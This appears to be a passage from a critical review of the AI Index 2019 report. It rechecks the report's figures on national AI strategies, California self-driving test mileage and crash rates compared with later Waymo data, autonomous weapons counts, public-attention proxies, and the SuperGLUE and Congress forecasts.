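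The published ranking seems useful for sorting countries into broad tiers. Readers can be fairly confident that the US leads in total activity and China comes second, since both indexes show this order and the gaps are large. For the countries below them, the individual indicators are more informative than a change of a few places in the ranking.

### Counting strategy documents

The 2019 tool had no indicator for government policy. Perrault and colleagues covered policy separately with the National AI Strategy Radar, a system built by the consultancy PwC. The software extracted the text of each policy document, identified the countries named in it, and applied topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a theme. It found academic partnerships in 94% of the documents, AI research and development in 48%, AI governance in just over 42%, and consumer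 protection and fairness in 2%.

The report gives the number of documents as 37 in the text and 48 in the chart's caption, but the list in its appendix has 50 entries. A total of 37 can't produce the reported 94%, because 34 documents would be 92% and 35 would be 95%. A total of 48 or 50 could, and in either case the 2% for consumer protection and fairness is a single document.

The choice of documents matters more than their number. The appendix labels 29 of the 50 as "Global", and most of those came from universities, think tanks and individual researchers. They include a paper on how many jobs computers could take over, a report on global catastrophic risks, and the AI Index's own 2017 edition. The 94% therefore doesn't measure the share of governments that plan to work with universities, and it may be high partly because academics wrote so many of the documents. PwC used only texts in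 English or English translation, and the editors were still looking for official strategies that mention Latin America, Africa and Central Asia. Canada isn't on the list, although it had launched a national strategy in 2017.

The 2% for consumer protection and fairness deserves even less trust. The same report lists fairness among the challenges mentioned most often in 59 documents on AI ethics. Those are different documents, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But PwC's list also includes a framework for assessing the effects of algorithms used by public agencies, and it would be surprising if that left out fairness. The figure may be low more because of how the software divided up its themes than because governments neglected the subject.

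A separate list in the appendix, which PwC's staff or the editors compiled by hand, shows how many countries have a strategy. It covers 26 countries: 15 with a strategy or policy in place, 6 developing one, and 5 with related activity only. The boundaries between these groups are loose. Australia is among the 15 because it has a digital economy strategy and some funding, while Austria is among the last 5 even though its entry describes a council that is developing a national AI strategy. Qatar is missing from the list, although its strategy is among PwC's 50 documents.

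A current count of national strategies depends on the same decisions about what qualifies. The usual starting point is the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a catalogue of national strategies and policies. It tracked 60 countries when Fattorini and colleagues described it in 2024, but that figure is not a count of countries with a strategy. They searched the web to build their own yes-or-no indicator of whether a country has one.

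Such counts don't measure how much a government is doing. The 2019 list puts Germany, which had earmarked €3 billion for AI research and development, in the same category as Australia, which had set aside $29.9 million. It doesn't show whether either government spent the money or whether the plans changed anything. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that their policy data lack government budgets for AI, and they gave the policy pillar a lower weight for that reason. To judge a country, a reader would need to check how later budgets and laws carried out its strategy, if they did.

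## How to check the figures on autonomous systems, public attention and language tests

In the report's one highlight from the chapter on autonomous systems, Perrault and colleagues write that self-driving test mileage in California and the number of companies testing both grew more than sevenfold between 2015 and 2018. In the chapter itself, they write that companies and vehicles grew sevenfold, at around 90% a year, while miles grew fourfold, at 64% a year. The yearly rates fit the chapter's version, since 1.9^3 is 6.9 and 1.64^3 is 4.4, so the highlight looks like an editing slip.

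Test mileage also grew much less steadily than a rate of 64% a year suggests. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) reported a rise from about 500,000 to over 2 million miles in the last reporting period, so nearly all of the three-year increase came in one year. Two companies did about 80% of the driving. Brasuell (2019) reported 1.2 million miles for Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, and 447,621 for Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The number of licensed companies is therefore a poor measure of how much driving took place.

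### Mileage after 2018

Test mileage has been erratic since then. It fell by about 800,000 miles to nearly 2 million in the 2020 reporting year, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021). California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that it passed 9 million in 2023, then halved to 4.5 million in 2024. It was back above 9 million in 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

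The state's totals cover only miles driven under testing permits. Companies don't have to include miles from commercial services run under deployment permits, so the drop in 2024 doesn't mean that self-driving cars drove less. Waymo drove about 18.5 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco and Los Angeles that year, according to figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). That is four times the state's test total for the year.

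Whether the 2015–2018 trend continued therefore depends on which miles are counted. Growth of 64% a year from 2.05 million miles would give 65 million in 2025, about seven times the actual test mileage, and 107 million in 2026. Waymo reports 149.5 million driverless miles in its two Californian areas up to June 2026, and its earlier release gave 91.4 million up to December 2025. That is an increase of 58 million miles in half a year, or a yearly pace of 116 million. So the old growth rate greatly overestimates testing but comes surprisingly close for all driving, though the match is partly luck, given how uneven the growth was. California has proposed rules that would require companies to report both kinds of mileage.

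### The 2018 crash rate

Perrault and colleagues called crashes per million autonomous miles the simplest and most reliable measure of safety. In 2018, test cars in California had 46 crashes in autonomous mode over 2.05 million miles:

46 / 2.05 ≈ 22.4 crashes per million miles

For human drivers, the editors used the University of Michigan transportation institute's estimate of 4.1 crashes per million miles, adjusted for unreported crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have had 8.4 crashes over the distance in which the self-driving cars had 46, so the self-driving rate was about 5.5 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the self-driving rate is roughly 16 to 30 crashes per million miles.

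The weakness is that companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Teoh and colleagues, who work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), note that California required companies to report crashes with any amount of damage, while human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds about $1,000. Adding unreported human crashes to the comparison helps only if they resemble the minor contacts that companies report, and nobody knows whether they do.

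The IIHS researchers also read the descriptions of 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal road-safety regulator from 2021 to 2024, mostly under a similarly broad rule, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% qualified, even with the doubtful cases included. If the same share applied in 2018, about 10 of the 46 crashes would have qualified, or 4.9 per million miles. The police-reported rate for human drivers in the cities the researchers studied was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. This calculation is rough, because the 22% comes from later fleets and ten crashes are too few to tell such rates apart. Still, the reporting rule alone could account for most of the 5.5-fold gap.

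The 2018 rate is also of little use for judging who caused the crashes. In most of them, a human driver ran into the back of a self-driving car that had stopped or was going straight, usually with minor damage. And because the test cars generally had a safety driver on board, the rate measures the combined performance of the software and the safety driver.

### Did the crash rate keep rising?

In a comment printed next to these figures, Roger McCarthy of McCarthy Engineering said he thought 22.4 was too low and expected the rate "to continue rising". He argued that the coding missed crashes in which the safety driver had switched off the automation moments before. He also noted that companies tested in near-ideal daytime conditions, and expected performance to worsen in rain, snow and fog.

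The coding of driving modes could have hidden only a limited number of autonomous collisions. AECCafe's *State reports show that robot cars aren’t ready for public roads* gives 75 collisions in California in 2018, apparently in all driving modes. If all of them belonged in the autonomous category, the rate would be 37 per million miles, or 1.6 times the published figure. The same article gives 29 collisions for 2017, when the cars drove about a quarter as far, so by this crude measure the rate fell between 2017 and 2018.

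Testing McCarthy's expectation requires a later crash rate under a similar rule. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) finds 455 separate crashes of driverless Waymo cars in the federal reports for 2021–2024. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the rate was about 9 crashes per million miles. The federal rule covers any crash within 30 seconds of the automation being on, which largely addresses McCarthy's point about switching it off. The rate is less than half that of 2018, but the comparison is between one company's driverless cars and a whole state's test fleet.

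A rate of 9 is still more than twice the human estimate that the AI Index used. Under the 2019 method, then, Waymo's cars would look more dangerous than human drivers. With stricter definitions of a crash, the result reverses:

| Waymo's driverless cars | Crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes, 2021–2024 (from Jang and IIHS) | about 9 | no equivalent count |
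| Crashes a person would report to the police, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crashes with any injury, up to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed, up to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The second row is based on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 for the two rates to be equal. That seems unlikely, since at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag puts the Austin sample at just 555,000 miles, enough for perhaps two or three crashes.

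Waymo's own figures need more care because the company adjusts the human crash rate it compares itself against. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Removing the second adjustment lowers the human injury crash rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures are not adjusted for unreported crashes and also show an 82% reduction. IIHS, which used whole urban areas and added no unreported crashes to the human total, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

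Waymo's staff also published a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles. They reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark.

The rear-end pattern from 2018 has lasted. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang finds that automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Automated cars may be hit more often because they brake abruptly. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, which is evidence against that explanation for Waymo.

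*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) is the one attempt to measure a trend that covers more than Waymo. It divides self-driving incidents from a public database by California's test mileage. The rate falls slightly, but the change is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, so the result is weak evidence for or against a decline.

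McCarthy's forecast was wrong for Waymo, at least in the conditions its cars have driven in. The company acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so his point about bad weather remains partly untested. Other operators don't publish comparable driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

### Autonomous weapons up to 2017

For weapons, the chapter uses data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose experts compiled a list of systems that countries were known to have deployed between 1950 and 2017. The experts sorted these systems into three groups: systems in which the machine itself decides to attack, systems that only handle targeting, and systems for other tasks, such as surveillance, logistics and bomb disposal.

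The total therefore covers much more than what most people would call autonomous weapons. Perrault and colleagues also write that at least 89 countries have automatic air defence systems, and that existing systems are largely defensive, with humans deciding when, where and against what kinds of target to use them. Quoting 89 as the number of countries with "killer robots" would be a serious misreading.

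The SIPRI data end in 2017, so they can't support a claim about later growth. Counts for the last few years may also be too low, because armed forces keep new systems secret and experts may learn of them only later. A count of known systems also leaves out how many units a country bought and whether it used them. Extending the trend would require a new count with the same definitions. The editors included no claim about weapons in their highlights.

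### Public perception without a poll

For the seventh chapter, "Public Perception", the editors counted mentions of AI by central banks, legislators and company managers, and added data on web searches and news. They didn't poll anyone, so these data measure public perception only indirectly. A rise in mentions could reflect enthusiasm, alarm or fashion.

The report ranks 14 central banks by their total mentions of AI over ten years, with the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve at the top. Such totals favour banks that publish a lot, and a central banker's speech is poor evidence of what the public thinks.

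The highlights of the AI Index 2019 report describe a significant increase in AI-related legislation in records "around the world", but the chapter covers only the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In Canada and the United Kingdom, mentions in parliamentary debates fell in 2019 after peaking in 2018. Many of the mentions are remarks in debates rather than legislation.

The share of earnings calls that mention AI rose 42-fold, from 0.01% in 2010 to 0.42% in 2018. The editors say the data cover about 3,000 companies listed in the United States. If each held four calls a year, there were about 12,000 calls a year, of which roughly one mentioned AI in 2010 and 50 did in 2018. One more such call in 2010 would have halved the growth. Fifty also seems low for 2018, when AI was already a popular business topic, so the percentage may not measure quite what its label suggests. A newer count,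 such as how many of the 500 largest companies mentioned AI in one quarter, would almost certainly be far higher, but it couldn't be used to extend this series.

Google Trends sets the busiest period to 100 and scales the rest to it, so it shows relative changes in interest but not the number of searches. Perrault and colleagues found that US searches for "artificial intelligence" had been slowly declining since early 2018, while mentions in the US Congress reached a record in 2019. Since these trends moved in opposite directions, at least one is a poor measure of public interest, and both may be.

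The news figures come from the GDELT Project, which monitors online news in 65 languages. Among articles on AI, 17.7% touched on jobs, 2.4% on bias and 0.99% on killer robots. But GDELT matched words, and "job" and "jobs" are extremely common. An article on a new AI product would count if it mentioned Steve Jobs or a job opening. For killer robots, an article had to use that phrase or "autonomous weapon", so the search could easily miss a story on military drones. Part of the 18-fold difference between jobs and killer robots must come from the choice of search terms. It would help to know how often "job" appears in news articles unrelated to AI, but the report doesn't give that figure.

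A topic's share of coverage also depends on which articles are counted. In the following chapter, algorithmic bias accounts for 11% of news coverage, over four times the GDELT figure, because that analysis covered only articles about AI ethics. Neither percentage measures how worried people are about bias. Later editions of the AI Index added opinion surveys, which are the better source for this because people answer such questions directly.

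### The Congress forecast

Perrault and colleagues predicted that the 2019–2020 US Congress would "undoubtedly become the most AI-focused US Congress in history". They measured this by counting the bills, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports that mentioned AI. The count for 2017–2018 was more than ten times that of earlier years.

The forecast came true. The AI Index's 2021 edition reported that the 2019–2020 Congress had more than three times as many mentions as the previous Congress. The prediction was fairly safe, because preliminary data already showed a further increase and a running count can't go down. The measure counts a bill that never reached a vote the same as one that became law, so "AI-focused" here means only that more documents used the term.

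### The SuperGLUE forecast

SuperGLUE scores AI systems on their average across eight language-understanding tasks. Its creators released it in May 2019 as a harder successor to GLUE, on which AI systems overtook non-expert humans the following month. By October, Google's T5 model had scored 88.9, just short of the human baseline of 89.8. The median Metaculus forecaster gave a 90% chance that a single model would average at least 90 by May 2020.

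Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) resolved as "No", after a final community forecast of 85%. The page lists 74 forecasters, so the 127 "human predictions" in the AI Index presumably included updated answers from the same people.

The milestone came at least seven months late. A later Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, resolved to 30 December 2020, so no model had reached the baseline of 89.8 before then, let alone 90. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* identifies Microsoft's DeBERTa as one of the first two systems past the baseline. By 14 June 2021, the best score was 90.4, according to another Metaculus question (2020), so the first score of 90 came between 30 December 2020 and that date. Finding the exact date for the original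 question would also require checking that the score came from a single model, since developers can enter several models combined.

The forecasters had some reason for confidence, since T5 had come within 1.1 points of the target in five months, with seven left. But the history of GLUE suggested a slower pace. Models had taken 13 months to pass its human baseline, and the same interval for SuperGLUE would have ended in June 2020, just after the deadline. SuperGLUE actually took about 19 months.

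A miss was five times as likely if the right probability was 50% rather than 90%. That is a reason to trust the forecast less, but it is hardly enough to judge the whole site.

Passing the baseline also didn't mean that a model understood language as well as people do. The human scores came partly from crowdworkers who had done a short training exercise and then labelled up to 30 examples per task. Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed both tests, told the AI Index that researchers were solving such benchmarks about as fast as they could invent them, but still hadn't solved language understanding "in any satisfying way".
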